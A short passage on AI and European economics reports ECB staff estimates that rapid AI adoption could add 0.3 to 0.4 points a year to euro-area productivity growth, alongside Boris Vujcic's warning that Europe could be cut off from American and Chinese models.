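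Restrictions could also come from abroad. European Central Bank staff estimate that adopting AI quickly and broadly would add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to euro-area productivity growth, which has been only 0.5% to 0.6%. But American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models, and the bank's vice president, Boris Vujcic, has warned that Europe could be cut off from them (Koranyi). He still thinks Europe should adopt AI quickly, because it was slow to adopt digital technology in the 1990s and 2000s.
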